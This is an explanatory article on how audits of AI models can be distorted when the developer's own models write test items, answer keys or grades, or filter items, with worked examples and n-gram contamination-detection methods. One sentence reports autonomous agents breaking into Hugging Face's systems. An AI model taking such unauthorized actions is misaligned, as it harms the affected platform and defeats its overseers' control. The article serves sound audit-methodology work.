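# Detecting evaluation data that comes from the audited developer's own models

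## Test material that comes from the developer being audited

An AI audit is an examination of an AI model, or of the company that built it, by an outside party. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of the most capable models as third-party verification of the developer's safety and security claims, combined with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. In much of this work, the auditor gives the model questions or tasks (test items), scores the replies against correct answers (the answer key) or passes them to a grader, and reports the result. Sometimes the developer's own models produced part of the test, and neither the auditor nor the reader knows. Readers then treat the result as independent evidence because they believe the developer did not write the test.

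Suppose an auditor wants to test how well a company's new model answers questions about laboratory safety. She has no chemists on her staff, so she buys 500 questions with answers from a contractor, who has the same company's public chatbot write them and corrects a few obvious mistakes. The new model scores 94%. Some of that score reflects knowledge of laboratory safety, but some may reflect only that the company's two models phrase things alike and make the same mistakes. The auditor can't tell from the questions and answers how much each contributed. Evidence of this kind is circular because it appears independent but depends on the output of the audited model or a related one.

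The nearest evidence on how often this happens comes from crowdsourcing, where researchers pay online workers for written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, conducted between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had run such studies, 44 had seen responses written by a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind a chatbot). Among those with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%, which may mean that newer researchers miss cases or that they have run fewer studies. Only five of the 44 had used an automated detection tool, and Velutharambath and colleagues judge reliable detection in this setting not yet feasible. The figures cover LLMs from any company, and crowd workers are not exam-writing contractors, so the survey makes it plausible, but does not establish, that contractors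 use the audited developer's models to write test material.

### Two directions of flow

Contamination is a better-known problem. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) defines it as any leakage of evaluation data into training data. A model that has trained on the test questions may recall the answers instead of working them out. When test material comes from the audited developer's models, text moves in the opposite direction, from a model to the test. The audited model need not have trained on any of the items, so every contamination check can come back negative.

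The usual remedies for contamination can make the second problem, circularity, worse. Evaluators who fear that a model has seen their test write new items or reword the old ones. In *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025) include several methods in which LLMs do the rewording, write the questions or score the replies. They also state that using LLMs as evaluators eliminates contamination risks. That may be true, but if the LLM comes from the audited developer, the audit depends on the developer's own model.

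An auditor can also test a model on questions that its predecessor wrote and that the model has also trained on. The questions might have entered the training data after an earlier audit, because someone published the test or because the auditor sent them through the developer's own interface. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data.

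A match between a test item and a training text does not show which came first. The test may have leaked into the training data, but it is equally possible that the developer trained on its own chatbot's output while a contractor copied test items from the same chatbot. Dates for both texts would settle the matter, but they may not have been recorded.

### Four places of entry

The developer's output can enter a test through the question, the answer key, the grader, or the choice of which items to keep.

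A question can favour the model that wrote it even when the answer key is correct. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had models generate test texts, mainly for machine translation, under explicit controls for variety. Each model's texts still carried its own style, which raised that model's score. Self-bias is the extra score a model gets on a test it wrote, compared with its score on an independent one. In these experiments, it was strong enough for each model to rank itself first.

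The mechanism is easier to see with the answer key, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chatbot's key is wrong on 50 of the 500 laboratory questions, and the audited model shares most of the chatbot's misconceptions. On those 50 questions, the audited model gives the same wrong answer as the key 40 times and the true answer 10 times. It also answers 430 of the other 450 correctly. Its true score is 440 out of 500, or 88%, but it scores 470, or 94%, against the faulty key. An unrelated model also answers 440 questions correctly but makes different mistakes. It is right on 400 of the 450 questions with a sound key and 40 of the 50 with a wrong one, and its errors on the last 10 don't match the key. It scores 400, or 80%, against the same key, which is 14 points below the audited model even though the two are equally able. *Silencer* (2025), a study of models that generate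 benchmarks (standardised tests for AI), defines self-bias in a way that separates the model that supplies the questions from the model that supplies the labels, so a researcher can vary one and hold the other fixed.

Free-form replies need a grader, which is often another LLM, called an LLM judge. In one case from 2026, the developer's model both wrote the questions and graded the replies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, investigated the behaviour of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 in a security incident of July 2026. It used its own version of Petri, a testing tool made by Anthropic. Anthropic describes Petri as using an "auditor" model to simulate scenarios and a "judge" model to score the transcripts. According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 played the auditor and also classified every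 reply, both for Mythos 5 and for the OpenAI models in the comparison. One set of tests had 225 runs per model. Because the institute disclosed this arrangement, a reader can allow for it, unlike the buyer of the spreadsheet. However, the method description does not establish how large that allowance should be. Xu and colleagues found that the bias grows when one model both writes the test and grades it.

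Petri itself is a smaller concern. Using a developer's software creates some dependence on that developer, but the circularity depends on which model's output fills the roles. AISI had already built on Petri for the tests in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which covered three Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5. Using human graders does not reliably avoid the circularity either. In the crowdsourcing survey, 58% of the experienced researchers had used crowd workers to evaluate model output, and some of those workers may have had a chatbot do the work.

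Of the four, the choice of items is the hardest to detect. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a first-person essay, describes a platform that pays mathematicians to write training problems. If the model solves a problem quickly, the platform deems it too easy and the writer earns nothing. Test makers can filter items the same way. If they use the audited model as the filter, its score will be too low, because they have removed the items it finds easy. Its score will be too high if they instead discard every item on which it disagrees with the answer key, on the assumption that the item is faulty. In both cases people may have written every word, so comparing texts won't reveal the filtering.

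### Related models and similar texts

The contractor might have used another company's chatbot, and the evidence could still be circular. Developers build language models in stages. Pretraining on a vast body of text produces a base model, which can continue a text but has had little training in following instructions. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, without copying any weights. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that outsiders can distil a leading model through its API, the interface through which other programs send it text.

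The model that writes the test items or grades the replies may come from a second company that fine-tuned a base model the audited developer released, or distilled the developer's chatbot. The audited developer may also have built on the second company's model. A contractor who truthfully declares that she used none of the audited developer's products may therefore still deliver circular evidence, so an auditor needs to test whether one model was derived from the other, as well as test the text.

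Most methods of comparing texts use n-grams or embeddings. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, characters or tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). If a test item and a stored document share a long run, one probably came from the other, or both came from a third text. Matching n-grams can miss reworded items. For example, "Which gas do plants take in during photosynthesis?" and "What gas does a plant absorb when it photosynthesises?" mean the same thing but share no two consecutive words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Comparing embeddings can catch such pairs, but as Ravaut and colleagues observe, somebody has to choose how close counts as a match.

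### What an auditor can see

How many of these comparisons an auditor can make depends on what the developer lets her see.

| What the auditor sees | What it consists of | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | The text the model returns | Put test items to the model; compare its writing style with theirs |
| Token probabilities | The probability the model assigns to each possible next token | Check whether the wording of an item is unusually predictable to the model |
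| Weights and activations | The learned numbers, and the model's internal states as it runs | Compare the model with a suspected relative |
| Training data | The texts the model learned from | Search for test items, or for another model's output |
| Output logs | The stored record of what the developer's models wrote, ideally with dates | Search for the test items themselves |

People who write about audits usually distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access. They agree that black-box access means seeing a model's answers but not its internals, but they agree on little else. Cheng and colleagues count access to training data as white-box. Brundage and colleagues put training data and logs in a separate class, "outside-the-box". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat training data as information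 about the model, graded separately from access to the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes serving logs as grey-box and training data as white-box. Because "grey-box access" may or may not include logs, it is safer for an auditor to name the material she saw.

Deeper access in the table does not necessarily make it easier to trace where test items came from. An auditor with the complete weights may be unable to learn that the chatbot wrote question 212, while an auditor with no access to internals could find out in minutes from a searchable log, provided the chatbot ran on the developer's servers. A model that the contractor ran on her own computer leaves no entry in that log. Goyal and colleagues give a more general reason not to assume that deeper access is better. They trained small neural networks to carry out three audit tasks with varying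 amounts of model access, data and computing power. Data and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how unequally a classifier treats two groups, but access was decisive for detecting that a developer had reported the model's response to a different input. None of the three tasks involved tracing test items, so the finding is a reason for caution here but does not measure how much access helps with tracing.

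Brundage and colleagues write that, as of January 2026, evaluators rarely if ever received training data or model internals. The fullest level of disclosure that Charnock and colleagues describe would help considerably here, since it includes the split between real and synthetic training data, the methods that generated the synthetic data, and controlled searches of the datasets. Outside investigators recently had less access than that. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions. Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

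### How financial auditors treat a company's own information

Even a full search of the output logs would not be conclusive, because the logs belong to the company under audit. Financial auditors routinely face the same problem, since the invoices and ledgers they check come largely from the client. If a company's accounts match its ledger, that is weak evidence that the accounts are right until someone has tested the ledger, because the same error or fraud can make both wrong.

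In the United States, *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of public companies, generally treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. Auditors may use the company's own information, but they must test either its accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over it, and judge whether it is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. The main concern is accuracy for an answer key and completeness for an output log, since a search of the log that finds nothing is unreliable if half the records are missing.

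A newer paragraph of *AS 1105*, which applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025), covers outside information that the company gives the auditor in electronic form. The auditor has to understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and test either whether the company changed it or the controls over that handling. The contractor's spreadsheet is the reverse case, because the company's information reaches the auditor through an outsider. *AS 1105* has no paragraph for that case, and it governs financial audits, so it is only a precedent for AI. Its reasoning still seems to transfer, since the auditor needs to know where the content originated and what happened to it on the way, and can't learn either from the name on the invoice.

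The PCAOB also requires auditors to assess whether a company's specialist who contributed to the evidence made judgments that the company can significantly affect. A developer that trained the grader has had ample opportunity to influence its grades. The PCAOB warns that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Getting 5,000 questions from the chatbot instead of 500 would narrow the margin of error around the 94% but would not make that figure more trustworthy.

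Test items that come from the developer can still be valid evidence. Suppose the developer's chatbot wrote 500 chemistry questions and their answer key. If a chemist with no tie to the company works through the questions and corrects the key, the model's right answers count, whoever wrote the questions. An auditor may even want the developer's own items, in order to rerun a test the developer has reported and see whether the score matches. A rerun is good evidence about the developer's reporting, but it can't independently confirm that the model is capable or safe. A test result supports a claim only to the extent that the result would have been different if the claim were false, and where the key repeats the model's mistakes, the model's wrong answers are marked correct. The chemist's check removes those mistakes from the key, but the questions are still the ones the chatbot chose.

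## How a score changes when the model wrote the questions or the answers

A model that writes a test's answer key can outscore a better model on that test. Suppose Model A writes the key for a 1,000-item test and gets 800 answers right and 200 wrong. When A later takes the test, it doesn't reproduce its key exactly, because language models choose their words partly at random. It matches the key on 760 of the 800 correctly keyed items and repeats its own error on 140 of the 200 wrongly keyed ones, so it scores 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. If it also gives the true answer on 40 of the wrongly keyed items, its real accuracy is still 80%.

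Model B comes from an unrelated developer. Like A, it is right on 760 of the correctly keyed items, but it is also right on 140 of the 200 that A got wrong, so its real accuracy is 90%. It gets no credit for those 140 answers because the key lists different ones. It makes the same mistake as A on only 10 items, which are marked correct, so it scores 770, or 77%. B therefore trails A by 13 points, although its real accuracy is 10 points higher.

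A short formula covers both models. Let $w$ be the share of items with a wrong key. On those items, let $r$ be the rate at which a model repeats the key's error and $t$ the rate at which it gives the true answer. Only these items distort the score, so

$$\text{score} - \text{real accuracy} = w\,(r - t)$$

For A this is 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.20), a gain of 10 points, and for B it is 0.2 × (0.05 − 0.70), a loss of 13. The laboratory questions in the previous section fit the same formula. With 50 wrong keys in 500, the audited model gained 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 6 points. The distortion can't exceed $w$, so a key that is wrong on 5% of items moves any one score by at most 5 points, although the gap between two models can shift by up to 10. A model's score rises if it repeats the key-writer's mistakes more often than it answers those items correctly, and falls if the reverse is true.

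### The answer key as a ceiling

Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, makes an argument about the models that score lower when another model writes the answer key. He works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has run TREC, a programme of tests for search systems, since 1991. Each system ranks documents for a query, and a human assessor's decisions about which documents are relevant are the answer key.

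Soboroff's argument starts from the ideal ranking, which puts every document that the key marks as relevant ahead of all others and so earns the maximum score. If a system finds a relevant document that the assessor missed, it departs from the ideal ranking and loses marks even though it is right. A test therefore can't measure performance better than that of whoever wrote the key, whether people or a model. Soboroff adds that one could equally well treat the system's output as the truth and score the assessor against it.

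In 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues scored TREC systems using an answer key of documents drawn at random from those the systems had returned. The best systems scored like the worst. Aslam and Savell later explained that this happened because the random key rewarded systems for returning what many others returned, and both the best and the worst systems returned unusual results. Soboroff concludes that treating one system's output as the truth measures how similar the other systems are to it.

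He also predicts that a better model will score below the older model that wrote the key, but his proof shows only that the better model can't get full marks. How their scores compare depends on how consistently the older model repeats its own answers (A scored 90%, not 100%) and on how many of its errors the new model still makes. Suppose a better Model C matches A's key on 98% of the correctly keyed items. On the wrongly keyed items, it repeats A's error 65% of the time and answers correctly the other 35%. Its real accuracy is about 85%, five points above A's, but it scores 91%, only one point above. So a better model need not score lower than the older one, but the score can hide most of its improvement.

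In an audit, this matters most when a low score is taken as a sign of safety. If a developer's older model wrote the answer key for a test of dangerous knowledge, the newer model is marked wrong on the questions it answers correctly and the older model got wrong, so the test understates the danger.

Soboroff allows an exception when the model that writes the answer key has information the tested models lack, for example because it was trained on human relevance judgments for the test queries. He also concedes that human-written keys have the same defect in principle, since assessors make mistakes and disagree. But a human assessor is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the audited model, while an older model from the same developer may well do so.

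### Wrong answers, chosen topics and familiar wording

Soboroff's argument doesn't estimate the size of the effect, but *Silencer* does. A model may score higher on its own test merely because that test is easier. To correct for this, *Silencer* divides each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test. It defines self-bias as this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on a test made by people.

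If the reference models average 70% on both tests, a model that scores 70% on the human-made test and 77% on its own test has ratios of 1.00 and 1.10, and a self-bias of 0.10. Self-bias is a fraction of the reference models' average score, not a number of percentage points.

Seven models wrote tests of mathematics and language understanding, took one another's tests and served as the reference group. They included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all seven are well behind today's best models. The human-made tests were the public benchmarks MATH and MMLU-Pro. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, or about 7 and 4 percentage points if the reference average were 70%.

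Contamination distorts the bias figures for single models. A model that has trained on MATH does unusually well on the human-made test, so its bias on every model-written test comes out too low, and the other models' bias comes out too high. The researchers observed this pattern and traced it to contamination. The average over all seven models is not affected, because the reference models' ratios on any one test must average 1. It is probably still slightly too low, because the reference group included the writer of each test, whose inflated score raised the group's average, which the researchers divided by.

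They then changed one ingredient at a time to see where the bias came from.

| Source of the bias | Test that isolates it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | Human questions, with a key by the model | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |
| Choice of topics | The model's questions, with someone else's wording and key | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
| Wording | Human questions and key, with the model's wording | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |

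*Silencer* attributes 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong answers. These percentages are shares of the sum of the three parts. In mathematics that sum is 0.137, well above the measured total of 0.103, so the parts overlap, and the percentages are better for ranking the causes than for dividing up the total. Wrong answers contribute more than three times as much as the choice of topics in both subjects, so the ranking is clear enough.

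The "someone else" in the table should have been a human annotator, but annotating so many variants by hand was impractical, so the researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini. Two of the seven test-writing models were also OpenAI's, which introduces a little of the circularity the study investigates. If o3-mini and GPT-4o make the same mistake, o3-mini will accept GPT-4o's wrong answer as right. This weakens the estimate for topics, but not the much larger estimate for wrong answers, which uses human-written questions and answer keys and doesn't involve o3-mini.

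A separate check does depend on that substitution. In it, o3-mini judged the mathematics keys to be right on 87.7% of items on average, ranging from 81.9% for Qwen-Plus to 92.7% for QwQ-32B. That would put $w$ between about 7% and 18%, so Model A's 20% is slightly worse than the worst of the seven.

The proposed remedy, also called Silencer, has several models build a test together. They merge their lists of topics, reword one another's questions, and revise their answer keys after seeing the others' answers. The method then combines questions from all the models, giving more weight to models whose tests agree with the pooled result. Across three subjects and two ways of generating tests, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation between scores on the model-made and human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

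Most of the reduction in bias came from mixing items from several models. For one of the two generating methods, repairing individual items lowered self-bias in mathematics only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling the items then lowered it to 0.022, and weighting them to 0.014. Self-bias was 0.030 when three models contributed and 0.005 when seven did. An auditor who knows whose model is under test could more simply leave that developer's models out of the pool. The weighting also carries a risk that the study didn't examine. Models that share an origin may agree because they make the same mistakes, and the weighting would reward that agreement.

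### When software supplies the answers

If wrong answer keys cause most of the bias, a test with model-written questions and an independent key should show little of it. *SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) comes close to such a test. Each item asks whether a version of a software package satisfies a rule such as "at least 1.2 but below 2". Claude, GPT and Gemini models proposed 60 items each, and another 60 came from the official test suites of three package managers. Chen and Liu discarded the models' suggested answers. Two independently written programs computed the answer to every item, and Chen and Liu kept only the items on which the programs agreed.

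Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, took the test in June 2026. None had a statistically significant advantage on items from its own family. The largest advantage was 10 points, for GPT-4.1. The only significant effect was that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower on items that Gemini had proposed. Chen and Liu had asked the proposing models for items that were as difficult as possible, which may lead a model to produce questions that are hard for itself.

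The result fits *Silencer*, but it is a weak test of the smaller effects. With 60 items and accuracy somewhat above 80%, sampling error alone is around 10 points in either direction. The biases from topics and wording in *Silencer* would come to about 2 points or less, too small for this design to detect. Each item also consists of little more than a version number and a rule, so it contains almost no prose that could be familiar to a model. *SemVerBench* does show that an auditor can sometimes produce the answer key without a model, when a program can compute the answers.

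### Tests without an answer key

For many tasks, no program can grade the answers. A sentence has many good translations, for example, so a grader has to judge each attempt. Xu and colleagues measured self-bias in translation with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. For each language direction, each model wrote 200 texts, and all three translated every text. Most directions were from languages with little training text (Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish) into English.

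Their measure uses ranks instead of scores. Write $\theta_{i,o}$ for the average rank of model $i$ on the test that model $o$ made, where 1 is best. With $n$ models in all,

$$\text{bias}_i = \theta_{i,i} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{o \neq i}\theta_{i,o}$$

This is the model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the others' tests, so a negative number means its own test favours it. The ranks below are averaged over the four translation directions into English, with each model both writing the texts and grading the translations.

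| Model ranked | On Gemini's test | On GPT's test | On Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Claude Opus 4 ranks first on its own test and last on the other two. Its bias is 1.123 minus the average of 1.564 and 1.782, or −0.550. A customer who used any one of these tests to choose a translation system would have picked the model that made the test.

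To separate the effect of writing from that of grading, Xu and colleagues kept the model-written texts but scored the translations with MetricX-QE, a neural network trained to rate translations. The bias shrank from −0.550 to −0.093 for Claude Opus 4, from −0.261 to −0.124 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from −0.294 to −0.239 for GPT-4.1. Replacing the grader would have removed most of Claude's advantage but little of GPT's. Google makes both MetricX and Gemini, so the grader isn't independent of all three developers, although Gemini's bias under it was not the largest. Separately, graders can favour models from their own family on tests that people wrote.

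The researchers found two ways in which a model's writing creates bias. First, a model that wrote a reference translation along with each text produced texts that it could translate more easily. Gemini's error score on its Bemba texts was 2.73 when it also wrote the references and 8.49 when it didn't. Second, each model reused its own stock phrases, so bias remained even when the models wrote only the source texts. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts contained ten or more repeated runs of four words, while none of Claude's did. Keeping only the most varied quarter of the texts reduced the bias for every model. GPT-4.1's bias was −0.296 on the least varied quarter and −0.195 on the most varied.

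These numbers probably overstate the effect in most audits, which use English or another language the models write well. For translation out of English, where the models wrote their texts in English, the absolute self-bias never exceeded 0.15 in either of the two languages tested. Xu and colleagues also tried open-ended chat prompts and report near-zero bias in English and Korean. Their figures for Gemini and Claude are consistent with that, but GPT-4.1's bias was −0.205 in English and −0.218 in Bemba, so changing the language made almost no difference.

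The standard of comparison also has a weakness, because a model's "true" rank is the average from two rival models, which have their own biases. The formula therefore measures how much more a model favours itself than its rivals favour it. If both rivals underrated Claude, Claude would look biased even if its own ranking were accurate. The MetricX results offer some protection against this, since no rival does the grading there.

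Self-bias matters less when one model is clearly better than another. On Bemba, the tests from Gemini, GPT and Claude gave nearly the same ranks to three weaker open models. Gemma 3, which Google makes as well as Gemini, ranked 1.125 on Gemini's test, 1.110 on GPT's and 1.160 on Claude's. These ranks show no sign of family favouritism, but Gemma was so far ahead of the other two open models that favouritism could hardly have raised its rank.

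### Items kept because a model failed them

A model can shape a test without writing any of it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions drawn from submissions by nearly 1,000 human experts. Before human review, several leading models attempted each question, and the organisers rejected those the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that stumped the models. In the first results, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. The paper calls such low scores "partially by design" and attributes the fact that they are above zero to chance variation between runs.

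In an invented example, a model answers half of a large pool of questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so it scores 50% overall. The test maker keeps only the questions the model fails on one attempt. Nine tenths of those come from the half it usually gets wrong, so it scores 18% on a second attempt. An equally good model whose strengths are unrelated to the first model's still scores 50%. If the test maker instead keeps only the questions the first model answers correctly, that model scores 82% on a second attempt.

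Models overlap in which items they get wrong, so filtering out the items that are easy for one model also lowers the scores of others. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect using four human-labelled tests and 18 language models. It used each model in turn to filter out easy items, then tested all 18 on the rest. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the strongest model was used as the filter, none scored above 45%, which is not far above guessing.

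Filtering hurt the model behind the filter most. Apart from the weakest models, which had no room to fall, nearly all dropped several places out of 18 when the filter came from the same pretrained model as they did, and none rose. Models unrelated to the filter also changed rank from one filter to another. Some of these changes may be noise, because models with similar scores swap places easily, but noise alone would also have moved some models up on tests filtered with their own pretrained model.

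In this experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the filter and the tested model separately from the same base model. The penalty therefore came from the shared base, and it would also arise if one company's model did the filtering and another company had built the audited model on the same base. The models were small by present standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and they classified text instead of writing it, so the size of the penalty may not carry over to chatbots.

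Phang and colleagues found similar signs where people had written questions to defeat a model. On two rounds of one such dataset, most models scored at chance, and RoBERTa-large, which the writers were trying to beat, scored markedly below chance. Phang and colleagues recommend against judging the difficulty of such a test by the score of the model used to make it.

Keeping only the questions a model fails also raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and the model knows the right answer to 80% of the questions. It fails 190 of the 950 questions with correct keys. It is marked wrong on almost all of the other 50, perhaps 48, because even a correct answer doesn't match the key. Questions with wrong keys then rise from 5% of those submitted to about 20% of those kept. Phang and colleagues saw something similar. Stronger filters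 left more items on which the human labellers had disagreed, though such items may be hard or ambiguous rather than mislabelled.

Expert review should catch many of these errors but misses some. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason through physics problems, closely reviewed 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. The 99 were text-only questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the rate may not hold for the whole exam. On these 99 questions, a model that made no mistakes would score at most 84% against the original key. To score higher, a model would have to repeat some of the key's errors, which would suggest that it had trained on the answers or shared the mistakes of whoever wrote them.

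## Matching word sequences with n-gram overlap

The simplest way to trace a test item is to search for its exact words in other text. Developers have done this since at least 2019 to find test questions in their training data. An auditor can run the same search on text that a developer's models generated.

### From a question to a score

A program first normalises the item and the documents by removing differences that don't matter, such as capital letters, punctuation and extra spaces. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training dataset, also removed very common English words, exam instructions and other boilerplate. The program then cuts the item into n-grams, moving along one word at a time, so an item of $L$ words gives $L - n + 1$ of them. It looks up each one in a quickly searchable index of the documents' n-grams. Finally, it divides the number found by the total and flags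 the item if this share reaches a chosen threshold.

Here is an invented 30-word question for the laboratory safety test: "A researcher spills about fifty millilitres of nitric acid onto a steel bench right beside an open bottle of acetone. What should she do first, before she starts cleaning up?" With n = 13, the question has 18 runs, the first covering words 1 to 13 and the last covering words 18 to 30. Suppose the developer's chatbot wrote the question and the contractor changed word 15, "beside", to "near". Thirteen of the 18 runs contain that word, so only the first two and the last three still match. The share of matching runs falls from 100% to 5 out of 18, or 28%.

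If she instead changed word 10 ("onto" to "on") and word 20 ("acetone" to "ethanol"), every run would contain a changed word and the share would be zero, even though the question is still recognisably the chatbot's. Changing every 13th word is enough to hide an item of any length from the search.

Shorter runs are more likely to remain intact after editing. With n = 8, the question has 23 runs, and 7 of them are unchanged after both edits. Shorter runs also appear more often in unrelated texts, so a smaller n misses fewer copies but produces more false matches.

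### The settings developers have used

Developers have never agreed on a run length or a threshold. Ravaut and colleagues collected the settings from earlier model reports:

| Model | Length of run | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 words | Report the share of a test set's runs that occur in the training data |
| GPT-3 | 13 words | Flag an item if any run matches |
| PaLM | 8 words | Flag an item if at least 70% of its runs match |
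| GPT-4 | 50 characters | Look for shared strings of this length |
| Llama 2 | More than 10 tokens | Compute the share of an item's tokens that lie in matching runs, allowing up to four differences |
| Llama 3 | 8 tokens | As Llama 2, but choose the threshold by its link to higher scores |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 10 words | Delete any training text that shares a run with a test item |

These rules give different results for the nitric acid question. With word 15 changed, GPT-3's rule still flags it because five runs match. PaLM's doesn't, because only 15 of the 23 eight-word runs (65%) match. With words 10 and 20 changed, neither rule flags it, but Qwen2.5-Coder's does because one run matches. That run, "what should she do first before she starts cleaning up", could come from a question about any spill.

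A match also doesn't show that a model's score changed. According to Ravaut and colleagues, the developers of GPT-3 and PaLM found mostly small differences between scores on matched and unmatched items. Another group deliberately included test items when training GPT-2 from scratch, and found that Llama 2's rule did not identify those items effectively.

GPT-3's 13-gram setting is still in use. *MiST* (2026), which trains models for cybersecurity, discards a training text if it finds a single shared 13-gram. *Tmax* (2026), a study of models that operate a computer's command line, also flags a task on one 13-token match. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a study of synthetic textbooks, uses the same one-match rule and therefore describes its counts as upper bounds.

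Other reports from 2026 use shorter runs but require more evidence. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes using decon, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI. Decon looks for a shared run of 8 tokens, extends the match token by token, and scores the overlap so that rare runs count for more than common ones. Short items have to match more closely than long ones. The developers deleted every training document that scored 0.85 or higher. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on NVIDIA's models, describes how NVIDIA combines a search for runs of both 8 and 13 words with embeddings and an LLM judge.

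NVIDIA also measured how much the word search finds by itself. The researchers altered the questions of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, in 13 ways and at four strengths. The alterations ranged from slight, such as changed capitalization, to drastic, such as translation or the removal of many words. A rule that required half of a question's runs to match found 26.3% of the 4,361 altered versions and flagged none of 731 questions from a different programming test. A match at this threshold is therefore credible, but a failure to match is weak evidence that an item is not a reworded copy. A contractor who corrects only a few obvious mistakes would be easier to catch than the 26.3% suggests, because many of NVIDIA's alterations went much further.

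An n-gram search can miss translated text completely. For that reason, *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a training dataset in 36 languages, removed test items from its English source texts before translating them. An auditor whose test is in Greek should likewise search for an English version of each item.

### Searching the web with Infini-gram mini

Comparing 500 questions with one textbook is easy, but a web-scale collection holds tens of terabytes of text. *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a search system that makes the comparison practical at that scale.

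Earlier systems often relied on a suffix array, which is a list of every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each position. This sorting groups all occurrences of a phrase together, so a program can find them without reading the whole text. However, the method needs a lot of storage, about six times as much as the text itself in the original infini-gram.

Infini-gram mini uses an FM-index, a compressed structure that biologists use to search genomes. For each position in the suffix array, it stores the character that comes just before that position in the text. Positions followed by similar text tend to have the same character before them (before "itric acid" it is nearly always "n" or "c"), so the stored characters compress well. The program can rebuild the original text from these characters, so it doesn't need to keep the text itself, and it keeps only every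 32nd entry of the suffix array. To find a phrase, it works backwards from the last character, narrowing the block of possible positions with each step. The number of steps depends on the length of the phrase, not the size of the collection.

The index takes up 44% as much space as the text. Xu, Liu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on a single machine with 128 virtual processors, and estimate that 75 such machines would need 19 hours. Counting the occurrences of a 50-character string took under two seconds on each collection they timed. The nitric acid question contains about 20 such strings, so a test of 500 similar questions would need some 10,000 counts, which would take around five hours if run one after another.

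The system's contamination score is the share of an item's 50-character strings that occur at least once in the collection. A new string begins at each word. If $S$ is the set of strings from one item,

$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of strings in } S \text{ that occur in the collection}}{|S|}$$

An item is "clean" if $\eta$ is below 20%, "suspicious" from 20% up to 80%, and "dirty" at 80% or above. These cut-offs come from the Llama 2 report.

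Xu, Liu and colleagues applied the score to 24 benchmarks, using at most 1,000 items from each. They searched two text collections, the Pile (text up to 2020) and DCLM-baseline (filtered text up to 2022), as well as successive web crawls from early 2025. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for ten of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Pile | DCLM-baseline | First 2025 crawl | Second 2025 crawl |
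|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 5.9 | 16.2 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
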